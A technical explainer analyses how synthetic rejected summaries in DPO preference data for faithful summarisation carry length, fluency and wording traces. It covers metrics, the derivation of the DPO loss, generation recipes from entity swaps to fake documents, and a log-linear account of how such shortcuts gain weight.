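# Length and style shortcuts learned from synthetic rejected summaries in preference-optimised summarisation

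## Faithful summaries, preference pairs and what training accuracy counts

Language models write fluent summaries, but these sometimes state things that the source document does not support. Developers try to correct this by training on preference pairs, each consisting of a better (chosen) and a worse (rejected) summary of the same document. The rejected summary is often synthetic, meaning that a program or a second language model made it, for instance by inserting an error into a good summary, and no person has judged it. Synthetic rejected summaries tend to differ from the chosen ones in length, fluency or wording as well as in their facts, and a model in training can learn those differences instead of the factual ones.

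Take an invented newspaper item:

> The Harwick town council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Lane footbridge for repairs. Engineers found corrosion in two of its supports in March. The work will cost £340,000 and should finish by October.

The chosen summary reads:

> Harwick will close the Mill Lane footbridge for repairs after engineers found corrosion in two supports.

And the rejected one:

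> On Tuesday the Harwick town council voted to close the Mill Lane footbridge for repairs, after engineers found corrosion in four of its supports in March.

The developer wants the model to learn that the number of supports has to match the article, but other rules fit this pair just as well. "Prefer the shorter summary" picks the right one (16 words against 29), and so does "avoid summaries that open with a day of the week". One pair can't separate these rules, and neither can thousands if the procedure behind the rejected summaries lengthened nearly all of them. A property such as length, which predicts the chosen summary without making it more faithful, is a shortcut feature. A model that has learned "shorter is better" will write shorter summaries and may still get the number of supports wrong.

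### What counts as faithful

A summary is faithful when the source document supports every claim in it. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, call this a conjunctive rule because a single unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. A faithful summary may paraphrase the document and include anything a reader can infer from it.

The usual names for the two kinds of error come from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020). An intrinsic error contradicts the source, as "four of its supports" does. An extrinsic error adds something that the source neither confirms nor rules out. A promise of a free shuttle bus during the works would have been an extrinsic error.

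Papers draw this boundary differently. Maynez and colleagues call an error intrinsic when it misuses names and facts already in the document. One of their examples is a summary that calls the politician Zac Goldsmith a "former London mayoral candidate", which the article neither confirms nor flatly denies. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls an error intrinsic when it contradicts the document, which is a simpler test to apply.

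A summary can also be true without being faithful to its source. One model in the 2020 experiments correctly added that a London mayoral election was the 2016 one, but the article did not mention this, so it counts as an extrinsic error. Such correct additions were rare. Over 90% of the extrinsic errors that annotators found in one-sentence summaries of BBC articles were false as well as unsupported, though the models were small by today's standards. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) tested models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*. They object that checking a summary only against its source also penalises useful context, which human writers add more often than models do. The objection is fair for ranking human writers against models, but the source-only definition is more practical for building preference pairs because the document is the only thing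 anyone has to consult.

### How developers score faithfulness

The oldest automatic measures compare a summary with another text. ROUGE, for example, counts the word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary, so a summary with one wrong number can still score very well. Question-answering metrics use several models to generate questions from the summary, answer them from the source and check whether the answers match those in the summary, which takes a lot of computation.

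Entailment metrics such as AlignScore use a model to estimate whether one text follows from another. These models often worked poorly when given the whole document at once. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) explain in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* that newer metrics split the source into segments or extract relations from it, test each piece and combine the results into one score. Maynez and colleagues found that entailment tracked human judgements of faithfulness better than ROUGE did.

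Large language models can also check a summary claim by claim. In *MaxIM* (2026), one model breaks a text into self-contained statements, replacing "it" and "they" with nouns, and another decides whether the source entails each one. The longer footbridge summary contains about five statements: the council voted on Tuesday, it voted to close the bridge for repairs, engineers found corrosion in the supports, they found it in March, and the corrosion affected four supports. Four of the five are true to the source, so the share of supported claims is 0.8, even though the summary fails the strict rule. Padding a summary with true claims raises this share. A summary with the same wrong number and only one true claim would score 0.5.

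Human annotators also disagree. *UniSumEval* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2024) collected three verdicts on each of 8,133 summary sentences, and gave annotators both highlights of likely relevant source passages and a language model's own verdict. Agreement still averaged only 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and fell to 0.42 for medical literature. *LongEval* (2023) reports higher agreement when annotators judge short spans than when they rate a long summary as a whole.

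Whole-summary labels can also miss unfaithful sentences. Zhang and colleagues had five language models judge the summaries in four benchmarks sentence by sentence. Depending on the benchmark, all five models flagged an error in between 2% and 40% of the summaries that people had labelled faithful. An annotator checked 78 of the flagged sentences and confirmed 61 as unfaithful. The sample is small, but it suggests that people often approve a summary that is mostly right.

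### From preference pairs to the DPO loss

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given everything before it. The probability of a whole summary is the product of its tokens' probabilities, though in practice programs add their logarithms instead. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on good summaries to raise their probability. Preference optimisation raises the probability of a chosen summary relative to that of a rejected one.

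The older recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model, a separate network that gives a score r(x, y) to a summary y of a document x. They fit it to the pairs through the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of being preferred:

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Here y_w is the chosen summary, y_l is the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The developers then train the summariser to produce high-scoring summaries, with a penalty for departing from its original behaviour.

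Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. Their method is DPO. It starts from the fact that maximising reward under this penalty has a known solution:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, β is a constant that sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

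r(x, y) = β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

Nobody can afford to compute Z(x), because it sums over every possible summary. But it depends only on the document, so it cancels as soon as one summary's reward is subtracted from the other's, and the Bradley-Terry model needs nothing except that difference. What remains is a loss that contains only the two language models:

L_DPO = − E [ log σ( β log [ π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − β log [ π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] ) ]

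π_θ is the model in training, θ stands for its parameters, and E is the average over the pairs in the dataset. Each of the two terms inside σ is an implicit reward: β times the log of the ratio between the trained and the reference model's probability of a summary. The margin is the implicit reward of the chosen summary minus that of the rejected one. As the margin grows, the loss shrinks.

This example uses invented numbers for the footbridge pair, with β set to 0.1. An earlier edition of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual page for DPO in the open-source training library TRL, describes values from 0.1 to 0.5 as typical.

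| Summary | Log probability, reference model | Log probability, trained model | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −24 | −22 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Rejected | −41 | −46 | −5 | −0.5 |

The margin is 0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.7. Since σ(0.7) is about 0.67, this pair contributes −log 0.67, or roughly 0.40, to the loss. Before the first update the two models were identical, so the margin was 0 and the pair contributed 0.69.

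Only the difference matters, so if the trained model had put the chosen summary at −26 and the rejected one at −50, the margin would still be 0.7, even though both would have become less likely than at the start. A similar pattern is apparently common. The current edition of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* notes that DPO typically works by making the rejected text less likely rather than by making the chosen text more likely.

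### What training accuracy counts

TRL logs accuracy during training and evaluation as "rewards/accuracies". Hugging Face defines this as the proportion of examples in which the chosen text has a higher implicit reward than the rejected text, meaning the pair has a positive margin.

Training accuracy counts only the sign of the margin. A pair with a margin of 0.7 adds as much as a pair with a margin of 0.001 or 12. A separate entry, "rewards/margins", records the average size. No step of the calculation checks facts. The log probability of a summary is a sum over its tokens, so the drop of 5 in the table could come almost entirely from "On Tuesday the Harwick town council" and hardly at all from "four". The pair would count as correct whichever tokens caused the drop, so accuracy can rise without any improvement in faithfulness.

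Training accuracy is the share of preference pairs on which the margin matches the label, so a figure of 95% does not mean that 95% of the model's summaries, or of the claims in them, are accurate.

### Why developers use synthetic rejected summaries

Cost is the obvious reason. Song, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* that the UniSumEval annotations cost more than $30,000 for 2,025 summaries, or about $15 each. At that rate, annotating the 125,000 summaries in their own dataset would have cost over $1.8 million, so they used language models to generate the feedback. The $15 also covers completeness and conciseness, so faithfulness labels alone should cost less, though checking a claim against a long document is slow.

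A cheaper option is to ask people which of two summaries they prefer overall, but such judgements give little weight to facts. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers mark ten types of error in model-written news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and a different group rate the overall quality of the same outputs. When they fitted the overall ratings to the errors, refusing to answer lowered a rating the most, while factual errors and misstatements of the input counted for much less. In a follow-up with outputs of varying tone, crowdworkers also reported fewer of these two kinds of error than the researchers found in their own careful check, and the gap was wider when the text sounded assertive.

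Training on overall preferences can make a summariser less faithful. Ye and colleagues used human preference labels for TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with short summaries, to train three models with RLHF, and compared each with its fine-tuned starting point. AlignScore, a factuality metric, fell from 84.9 to 73.1 for BART, from 89.6 to 81.5 for GPT-J and from 91.4 to 90.2 for LLaMA. However, FactCC, another factuality metric, rose slightly for GPT-J. Because the models were trained using RLHF with a reward model, the result is stronger evidence about the labels than about DPO.

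Overall judgements can still favour the summary with better content. In the study by Liu and colleagues, raters found the summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 more coherent than the human-written ones but ranked the human-written ones higher overall, in line with the scores for faithfulness and informativeness. The raters also scored each quality separately, which may well have kept their attention on content.

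Synthetic rejected summaries avoid both problems. A developer who changes "two" to "four" knows which summary is worse and why, and needs no annotator. Song and colleagues describe an earlier dataset of this type, SynFacEdit. Language models altered good summaries to produce its roughly 5,000 pieces of feedback, which cover faithfulness alone. The method depends on the edit changing only the fact, but in the footbridge pair the edit also added thirteen words.

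## How rejected summaries are made and what traces they carry

Rejected summaries carry traces of the method used to make them, such as extra words or another writer's phrasing. These traces depend mostly on how much of the summary the method rewrites and on whether the same writer produced both the chosen and the rejected summary.

Most of the recipes are older than DPO. Researchers first used them for contrastive learning, which moves a model's internal representations of correct summaries closer together and away from those of incorrect ones. In *CLIFF*, Cao and Wang (2021) made incorrect summaries in several ways, mostly by editing reference summaries (those that come with a dataset). They illustrate the methods on a 16-word reference about a rare owl "found emaciated in Flintshire" that is "now recuperating well".

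| Method | What changes | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Entity swap | "Flintshire" becomes "Bettisfield", another place in the article | 16 |
| Mask-and-fill, one name | "Flintshire" becomes "a field in South Yorkshire" | 20 |
| Mask-and-fill, a relation | "emaciated in Flintshire" becomes "dead in London" | 16 |
| Regeneration from a name | Everything after "emaciated in" is new | 16 |
| Regeneration from a relation | Everything after "found" is new | 22 |
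| Low-confidence model output | The whole sentence is new | 19 |

In mask-and-fill, the language model BART fills blanks in the reference summary without seeing the article. One resulting summary describes an owl as both "dead in London" and "recuperating well", so a reader can reject it without seeing the article. Cao and Wang warn that mask-and-fill summaries may drift off topic and become too easy to detect. In regeneration, a summariser reads the article and the opening words of the reference, then writes its own ending.

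All six methods scored slightly higher than ordinary fine-tuning on QuestEval, a question-answering metric. With BART on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, the score rose from 33.09 to between 33.15 and 33.35. Using low-confidence model outputs as negatives tied for the highest score. Human judges saw a clearer difference. On 100 XSum articles, they rated summaries from the model trained on those outputs as more factual than the baseline's in 31.3% of comparisons and less factual in 7.0%. So imperfect negatives can help, at least in contrastive learning, whose loss is quite different from DPO's.

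### Swapping entities, numbers and negations by rule

The method that takes the least compute needs no generative model. A program swaps some of the names and numbers in a reference summary for others. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, illustrate the rules behind the FactCC metric on a sentence about Apple misleading iPad customers. The rules change "iPad" to "iPhone", change the version number, replace "its" with "her", insert "not" or repeat a word ("has has been").

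These edits barely change the length, but several of them damage the sentence in ways that anyone can see without reading the source. Repeating a word produces bad English. A rule that only adds "not" turns that word into a marker of rejected summaries, unless the developer also removes negations from other summaries. Swapping names without checking their type can produce nonsense, such as "Mill Lane will close the Harwick footbridge" for the footbridge article, where Mill Lane is a street. Cao and Wang avoid the worst of these errors by swapping only names of the same type.

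Chosen summaries can also carry traces of how they were made. Adams, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?*, used contrastive learning on clinical, chemical and biomedical documents. They made incorrect summaries with entity swaps and mask-and-fill, while their correct summaries included paraphrases by GPT-3. The corrupted summaries scored higher on overlap with the reference (0.94 to 0.97) than the faithful paraphrases did (0.90 to 0.94). A model trained on such data could learn to treat GPT-3's phrasing as a sign that a summary is correct.

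When the chosen summary is an unaltered reference, a careful same-type swap comes closer than any other method in this section to producing a matched pair, in which the summaries differ in facts but hardly in length or style. Its main weakness is the kind of error it introduces.

### Synthetic errors and the errors summarisers make

Goyal and Durrett compared two sets of synthetic errors with errors they marked by hand in real summaries. The first set was FactCC's corruptions. For the second, they took a paraphrasing model's tenth-best version of each reference, since low-ranked paraphrases are more likely to contain errors.

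Neither set matched the real errors. In XSum summaries by BART, 60% of the errors were extrinsic. On CNN/Daily Mail, a news dataset with longer summaries that stay closer to the article, errors were rarer and came mostly from compressing or merging sentences. One summary described two boys as being in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there. Swapping one word for another rarely produces this kind of mistake. The rule-based set contained some errors about who did what, but almost all came from pronoun swaps.

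Goyal and Durrett trained detectors, classifiers that judge whether a summary is faithful to its document. The mismatch made these detectors less accurate on real errors. They scored over 90% on synthetic examples held back from training, but 64% to 77% on real CNN/Daily Mail errors and 51% to 54% on real XSum errors, where guessing gives 50%.

The detectors may have learned surface traces, but Goyal and Durrett did not test for this, and a difference in the kinds of error would be enough to explain the gap. Accuracy fell between datasets even when no synthetic data was involved. Their best detector trained on 2,000 human-labelled XSum summaries reached 79% on XSum, but no detector trained on those labels got above 56% on CNN/Daily Mail.

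Later work has kept the criticism but also found that unrealistic errors can be useful. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022) describes CO2Sum, a framework whose developers argued that a summary can have correct entities and still be unfaithful, and corrupted longer spans instead. Adams and colleagues, however, got good results from swaps and mask-and-fill. Chemists who checked the generated abstracts of 25 papers counted 1.90 errors per abstract from the most faithful model after contrastive training, compared with 3.24 before it. They also ranked the more faithful abstracts as slightly less relevant.

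### Asking a language model to insert errors

A language model can make subtler errors than a rule can and add whole unsupported sentences, but its output also has its own style. Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) noticed this in dialogue, where model-written hallucinations differed in style from the clean responses. Their paper, *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection*, warns that a detector can use differences in length or tone as shortcuts.

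Their remedy is to add a style guide to the prompt of the model that writes the hallucinations. To produce the guide, a language model reads the clean responses in batches, lists features such as length, tone and writing style, and merges the lists into a short set of guidelines.

Xie and colleagues measured the distance between clean and hallucinated responses on three dialogue datasets, using six different models as writers. Adding the guidelines reduced the average distance by 12.0%, 11.5% and 6.8%, so most of it remained. Some distance is unavoidable, because two of the three measures compare sentence meanings and the hallucinated responses were partly irrelevant or nonsensical by design. The third measure compares how often words of each frequency rank occur, which is closer to pure style. On that measure, HaluEval, an older collection of model-written hallucinations, was closer to the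 clean text than the study's own hallucinated responses were on two of the three datasets.

### TrueBrief

Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, tested a recipe of this kind with DPO, and on summarisation itself. They start from a ground-truth summary, which becomes the chosen one, and build the rejected summary in two steps:

1. A program picks out the named entities, and a language model replaces each with "a close but different value".
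2. Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, paraphrases part of the altered summary and adds ungrounded content. At the light level it rewrites one sentence, at the heavy level between half and all of them.

The prompt for the second step asks the model to preserve the meaning of the sentence but also invites it to "enhance the sentence with relevant details or insights". It does not ask for the same length. An invented example for the footbridge shows the probable result:

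> Harwick will close the much-loved Mill Lane footbridge for urgent repairs after engineers found worrying corrosion in four supports, raising concerns about safety across the town.

That is 26 words against 16 in the chosen summary, and the adjectives give it away before anyone has counted the supports.

Lakara and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes. They compared different mixtures of errors on the smallest model, which has 0.5 billion parameters. The faithfulness score is the share of statements that GPT-4o classified as supported.

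| Errors in the rejected summaries | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| None injected | 0.73 |
| Entity errors alone | 0.71 |
| Entity errors and light added content | 0.77 |
| Entity errors and heavy added content | 0.71 |
| Entity errors and both levels of added content | 0.74 |

Lakara and colleagues conclude that DPO is sensitive to data quality. They say that uncontrolled injection can make the model focus on the style of the chosen summary instead of its faithfulness. The drop from 0.77 to 0.71 fits this account, since heavy paraphrasing replaces more of the original wording.

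This explanation is an inference, because the study had no length-matched or style-matched control. A control could have Llama also paraphrase the chosen summary, without adding errors, so that both summaries in the pair have Llama's style. If heavy error injection then did as well as light injection, style would be the likely cause of the original difference.

The row for entity errors alone is hard to explain by style. Those pairs should differ least in style, because the procedure leaves the summary's structure untouched, yet they did no better than the heavily paraphrased ones. Perhaps entity errors cover too few of the mistakes the model makes. Heavy error injection might also fail because it makes the pairs too easy to tell apart. Adams and colleagues found a similar trend in contrastive learning, though they do not claim it is causal. Faithfulness improved by 0.179 standard deviations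 when the incorrect summaries were ones the model was likely to write, but by only 0.083 when they were unlikely.

The differences may also be partly noise. An appendix reports a standard deviation of 0.04 for the 0.77 score, and the highest and lowest scores in the table differ by only 0.06. The 0.73 score equals the main text's score for supervised fine-tuning without DPO, but the appendix reports that score as 0.75. DPO improved larger models less. It beat supervised fine-tuning by 0.86 to 0.84 at 1.5 billion parameters, and the two tied at 3 billion and 7 billion.

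Lakara and colleagues report that faithfulness falls as summaries get longer, so a model can raise its faithfulness score by writing less. If the rejected summaries were mostly longer than the chosen ones, DPO would encourage shorter summaries. But completeness, which GPT-4o rated from 1 to 5, did not fall. For the smallest model, it was 2.54 after supervised fine-tuning and 2.66 after DPO. This is evidence against a large loss of content, although the difference is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.19.

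In the same experiments, Lakara and colleagues tested whether several rejected summaries work better than one. They made three for each chosen summary, with progressively more paraphrasing, and used them in three ways. Sep-DPO treats each as a separate pair, Add-DPO averages their implicit rewards, and PL-DPO compares the chosen summary with all of them at once. With the smallest model, one rejected summary gave 0.77, Sep-DPO and Add-DPO gave 0.74, and PL-DPO gave 0.73. The order was similar at 1.5 billion parameters, with 0.86 for one rejected summary and 0.84 to 0.85 for several, and at 3 billion the gap almost disappeared.

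Lakara and colleagues call this "less is more" and suggest that extra rejected summaries add noise. But the extra summaries were also more heavily paraphrased, and heavy paraphrasing had already done badly on its own, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of number. Using three lightly altered summaries would have been a fairer test. Add-DPO is also at a disadvantage because its printed formula divides the sum of three rejected terms by four, which gives the rejected side less weight.

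### Summarising a fake document

A developer can alter the document rather than the summary, then summarise the result. Wang, Ladhak and colleagues did this in *Improving Faithfulness by Augmenting Negative Summaries from Fake Documents* (2022) to get errors closer to those that summarisers make. They trained one model to expand a reference summary into an invented article, then summarised that article with a second model trained to summarise articles. The invented article contains details that the real one lacks, and some of them end up in the summary.

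One example pairs the headline "zimbabwe crisis deal faces international doubters" with the rejected version "mugabe and opposition leader reached deal to end crisis". The original article reports that the two leaders will sign a deal, so the factual error is slight. But the wording is almost completely different, and the rejected version has nine words instead of six. A summariser wrote the rejected text from scratch, so it has that summariser's usual length and phrasing, while the chosen text has those of the reference.

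Wang and colleagues also used edit distance to discard a tenth of the new summaries, so that the rest would differ from their references. Filtering out near-copies sensibly removes some faithful summaries, but it also removes the most closely matched pairs.

Few recipes include a check that the rejected summaries are really unfaithful, but this one did. Three crowdworkers judged each of 100 summaries per dataset. By majority vote, they found 19% faithful to the real article on XSum, 34% on GigaWord (news headlines) and 32% on WikiHow (how-to articles). If a rejected summary is as faithful as the chosen one, the model can learn nothing about factual accuracy from the pair, only shortcuts based on length and style.

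In training, Wang and colleagues put a code in front of each document, one for reference summaries (faithful) and another for summaries from fake documents (unfaithful). After training, switching to the unfaithful code lowered ROUGE-1 on XSum from 45.26 to 37.29. They take this as a sign that the model could tell faithful summaries from unfaithful ones. But ROUGE measures wording, so a model that had only learned to write more or less like the references would show the same drop. The human ratings are better evidence, and they were mixed. Compared with ordinary training, the share of faithful summaries rose from 64% to 68% on XSum and from 70% to 73% on GigaWord, but fell from 87% to 84% on WikiHow.

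### Using a weaker model or a noisier decoder

Several researchers prefer model output to edited references because it contains errors the model actually made, but they then have to identify which outputs are wrong. Cao and Wang used the model's confidence, keeping a summary as a negative sample if the model had given the first token of a name or number a probability below 0.21. In one BART summary, the first token of the invented opponent "Manchester City" had a probability of 0.10, whereas the correct first name "Wayne" had 0.92.

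The summaries this filter rejects probably contain more names and numbers, because each one gives a summary another chance to fall below the threshold. A model could then learn to leave out specifics, which avoids errors but also removes content.

Confidence is also a rough guide to faithfulness. Wang and colleagues had crowdworkers check Cao and Wang's negative samples as well, and on XSum they judged 60% of them faithful, compared with 64% of ordinary summaries from the baseline model. The crowdworkers may have been lenient, since Cao and Wang's own annotators found extrinsic errors in 58.7% of BART's XSum summaries. Even so, many of the negative samples were probably no worse than the model's average output.

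Taking the rejected summary from a weaker model has a similar problem, because the weaker model's summary may be faithful. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) had four language models summarise news and dialogues, and used GPT-4o to mark the unfaithful passages. On CNN/Daily Mail, 64% of the summaries by a Llama model with 1 billion parameters contained such a passage, compared with 17% for one with 8 billion. A developer who marked every summary by the smaller model as rejected, without checking, would therefore reject a faithful summary about 36% of the time.

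On CNN/Daily Mail, only 14% of the tokens in the small model's unfaithful summaries were hallucinated. DPO compares whole summaries, so it also acts on the other 86%, which differ from the chosen text mainly because a weaker model wrote them. Huang and colleagues avoided this by penalising only the tokens marked as hallucinated. They did this with three training methods other than DPO, all of which improved faithfulness.

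Developers can make a rejected summary with a noisier decoder, so that the same model chooses its words more randomly. The summary then tends to contain less probable words and read less smoothly, although developers can also vary the decoder in ways meant to affect mainly the facts.

### Setting a human reference against the model's own output

In the last recipe, the developer marks the human reference as chosen and whatever the model writes as rejected, whether or not it contains an error. This assumes that the reference is more faithful, and often it isn't. Maynez and colleagues found unsupported or false content in about 75% of XSum's references. Goyal and Durrett cite this figure to explain why models trained on those references invent so much. Huang and colleagues add that reviewers generally prefer summaries by language models to the references in standard datasets. Liu and colleagues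 found the opposite for their human-written summaries, so the outcome probably depends on who wrote the references and how carefully.

Reference summaries and model summaries also differ in how much they copy. Adams and colleagues measured extractive density, roughly the average length of the passages a summary copies word for word. The references scored 1.97 for clinical documents, 3.53 for chemistry and 5.87 for biomedicine. Summaries by PRIMERA, a model fine-tuned on those references, scored 3.1, 9.2 and 13.0. If the rejected summary is always the model's own output, less copying predicts which summary is preferred. Copied text is usually faithful, so learning this shortcut could make summaries worse. The effect may be more complicated in practice, because Adams and colleagues found that contrastive learning improved faithfulness most when the incorrect summaries were fairly extractive.

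In a variant of this approach, the same model writes both the chosen and rejected summaries. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) used a model to turn hospital records into discharge instructions and then revise them with the help of hallucination detectors. It then applied DPO, with the first version as the rejected summary and the revision as the chosen one. This removes the difference between human and machine prose, but revision leaves its own patterns. For example, the chosen summaries will be shorter if the model mostly deletes doubtful claims.

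### The traces side by side

The table describes the rejected summary relative to the chosen one, which in the first two rows is an unaltered reference. Adams and colleagues measured the difference in copying, and Xie and colleagues measured the distance in style for dialogue. The other entries are expectations based on how each procedure works.

| Recipe | Length | Fluency | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
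| Rule-based swap | Same, or a word or two different | Lower if the rule repeats words or mixes types of name | Nearly identical |
| Errors inserted by a language model | Longer if the prompt invites detail | Similar or higher | Closer to the language model's style, especially after heavy rewriting |
| Summary of a fake document | Longer or shorter, depending on the summariser | Similar | New throughout, less like the reference |
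| Weaker model | Longer or shorter, depending on the model | Lower | The weaker model's habits |
| Noisier decoder | Longer or shorter | Lower as randomness rises | Rarer words |
| Model's own output against a human reference | Longer where the references are very short | Similar or higher | More copying from the source |

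## How DPO turns a systematic difference into a learned preference

Most of these recipes leave an average difference in length or wording between chosen and rejected summaries, and the DPO loss does not distinguish that difference from the factual one. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) worked out how much weight each kind of difference receives. Their analysis covers preference pairs in general, not just summaries, and uses a much simpler model in place of the language model.

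### A preference pair as a single difference

The simpler model is log-linear. It describes each summary by a fixed list of numbers, its features, and the log probability of a summary is a weighted sum of them plus a constant for the document. Two features are enough to show the mechanism. One scores the facts. The other scores brevity, so a shorter summary gets a higher number. If φ(x, y) is the list of features and the reference model has the same form, the trained model is

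π_θ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( θ · φ(x, y) ) / Z(x)

Here θ holds the weights, counted as changes from the reference model's, so θ = 0 before training. As before, Z(x) cancels in the margin, which leaves

β θ · Δφ, where Δφ = φ(x, y_w) − φ(x, y_l)

For the footbridge pair, Δφ amounts to "one error fewer, thirteen words fewer". Nothing else about the two summaries matters to this model. The DPO loss becomes

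L(θ) = − E [ log σ( β θ · Δφ ) ]

This is logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. Here the inputs are the differences between the two summaries, and the outcome is which one the developer marked as chosen. Logistic regression gives weight to any input that helps the prediction, so if the rejected summaries are usually longer, it gives weight to brevity.

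### The first update and the point where training settles

The gradient of the loss, which sets the direction of each update, is

− β E [ ( 1 − σ( β θ · Δφ ) ) Δφ ]

Each pair moves the weights along its own difference vector, Δφ. The factor in front of Δφ scales this move, and is close to β for a pair with a large negative margin and close to 0 for a pair with a large positive one. Before training, every margin is 0 and σ(0) is 1/2, so every pair has the same factor, β/2, and the gradient is −(β/2)μ, where μ is the mean of Δφ. The first update is therefore proportional to μ. If the mean difference in brevity is three times the mean difference in facts, the first update gives brevity three times the weight.

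Later updates could in principle undo this. To find out where training settles, Moya and colleagues replace the curve σ(z) with the straight line 1/2 + z/4, which is accurate for small margins. The gradient is then −(β/2)μ + (β²/4)Σθ, and it vanishes when

Σθ = (2/β) μ

Σ is a matrix of average products, E[ΔφΔφᵀ]. Its diagonal holds the mean square of each difference. The off-diagonal entry is the average product of the factual difference and the brevity difference, which is positive if pairs that differ a lot in facts also tend to differ a lot in brevity.

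Under the same approximation, the loss on a single pair is (margin − 2)²/8 plus a constant. Training then amounts to ordinary least squares. It fits the weights to bring every pair's margin as close to 2 as possible, using whatever features are available.

### Mean bias and leakage

In their main theorem, Moya and colleagues show that either of two conditions is enough, except in special cases, for a shortcut feature to keep some weight once training converges.

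Mean bias is a nonzero average difference in the shortcut feature (μ_brevity ≠ 0). If a prompt invites a language model to add details while it inserts errors, the rejected summaries will be longer, which creates a mean bias towards brevity.

Leakage occurs when the shortcut feature correlates with factual quality, meaning that the off-diagonal entry of Σ is nonzero. If heavier rewriting adds more errors and more words, the least faithful rejected summaries will also be the longest.

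With two features, scaled so that the diagonal of Σ is 1, and with ρ as the entry off the diagonal, the solution is short enough to write out:

βθ_facts = 2( μ_facts − ρ μ_brevity ) / ( 1 − ρ² )

βθ_brevity = 2( μ_brevity − ρ μ_facts ) / ( 1 − ρ² )

The table shows three invented datasets, all with ρ = 0.2.

| Mean difference (facts, brevity) | βθ for facts | βθ for brevity |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.3) | 0.08 | 0.58 |
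| (0.3, 0) | 0.63 | −0.13 |
| (0.3, 0.06) | 0.60 | 0 |

In the first dataset, the weight on brevity is seven times the weight on facts, although the mean difference in brevity is only three times as large. The correlation explains the difference between these ratios. Without it, the weights would be 0.60 for brevity and 0.20 for facts. The correlation barely changes the weight on brevity but more than halves the weight on facts.

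These weights have a large effect on what the model writes. With β = 0.1, θ is about 0.83 for facts and 5.8 for brevity. One unit of either is the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the two summaries in a pair. Making a summary one unit more factual multiplies its probability by about 2.3 relative to an otherwise identical one, while making it one unit shorter multiplies it by about 340. A larger β would shrink both effects, but the weight on brevity would still be seven times the weight on facts.

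The second dataset shows leakage alone. Chosen and rejected summaries have the same average length, yet brevity gets a weight of −0.13, a mild preference for longer summaries. In the least-squares reading, this weight is negative because the weight on facts gives the largest margins to the pairs with the largest factual gaps, where the chosen summary tends to be shorter, and a small penalty on brevity evens out the margins. Balancing average length across a dataset therefore does not necessarily remove length as a shortcut, though in this example the weight on brevity is only a fifth the size of the weight on facts.

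In the third dataset the two channels cancel. Human labels can produce such cancellation systematically, though Moya and colleagues set these cases aside because they require an exact coincidence between μ and Σ. Suppose annotators judge only the facts and make random errors of the kind the Bradley-Terry model describes. With enough data, logistic regression recovers the rule behind their labels if it assumes the right form for that rule and has access to the features the rule uses. The exact optimum then gives brevity no weight, however closely brevity correlates with facts.

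Synthetic rejected summaries don't have this protection. The procedure that inserts errors also adds words, so the longer summary is more likely to be the rejected one even among pairs with the same factual gap. The theorem therefore applies more directly to this data than to careful human judgements.

### Why more pairs from the same recipe do not help

μ and Σ are properties of the recipe. With 1,000 pairs a developer gets a rough estimate of them, and with 100,000 a precise one, so in the first example a larger dataset only brings the weights closer to 0.08 and 0.58. To change where training settles, the developer has to change the data, for example by adding equal pairs.

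The learned preference for brevity does no harm on test pairs built with the same recipe, where the chosen summaries are still usually shorter, but it becomes harmful when the link between brevity and faithfulness weakens or reverses. This happens as soon as the summariser is in use, because the alternatives are then other summaries it might write itself, and the unfaithful ones are not padded.

Moya and colleagues checked the claim about data volume on a small neural network whose inputs mixed real and shortcut features nonlinearly. They trained it on between 2,000 and 128,000 pairs, then tested it on pairs in which the shortcuts pointed the wrong way. Accuracy levelled off at about 25%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The design unusually favoured the shortcuts because one of them tracked an item's true quality with much less noise than the real features did.

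A different argument leads Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, to a similar conclusion. They consider datasets in which one model writes every chosen text and another writes every rejected text. Take any trait that a text either has or lacks, and let p_c and p_r be the shares of chosen and rejected texts that have it. A classifier that looks at nothing but this trait picks the chosen text with accuracy

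1/2 + |p_c − p_r| / 2

If 10% of chosen summaries and 80% of rejected ones open with a day of the week, a classifier that uses only this feature to tell them apart is right 85% of the time, regardless of the number of pairs.

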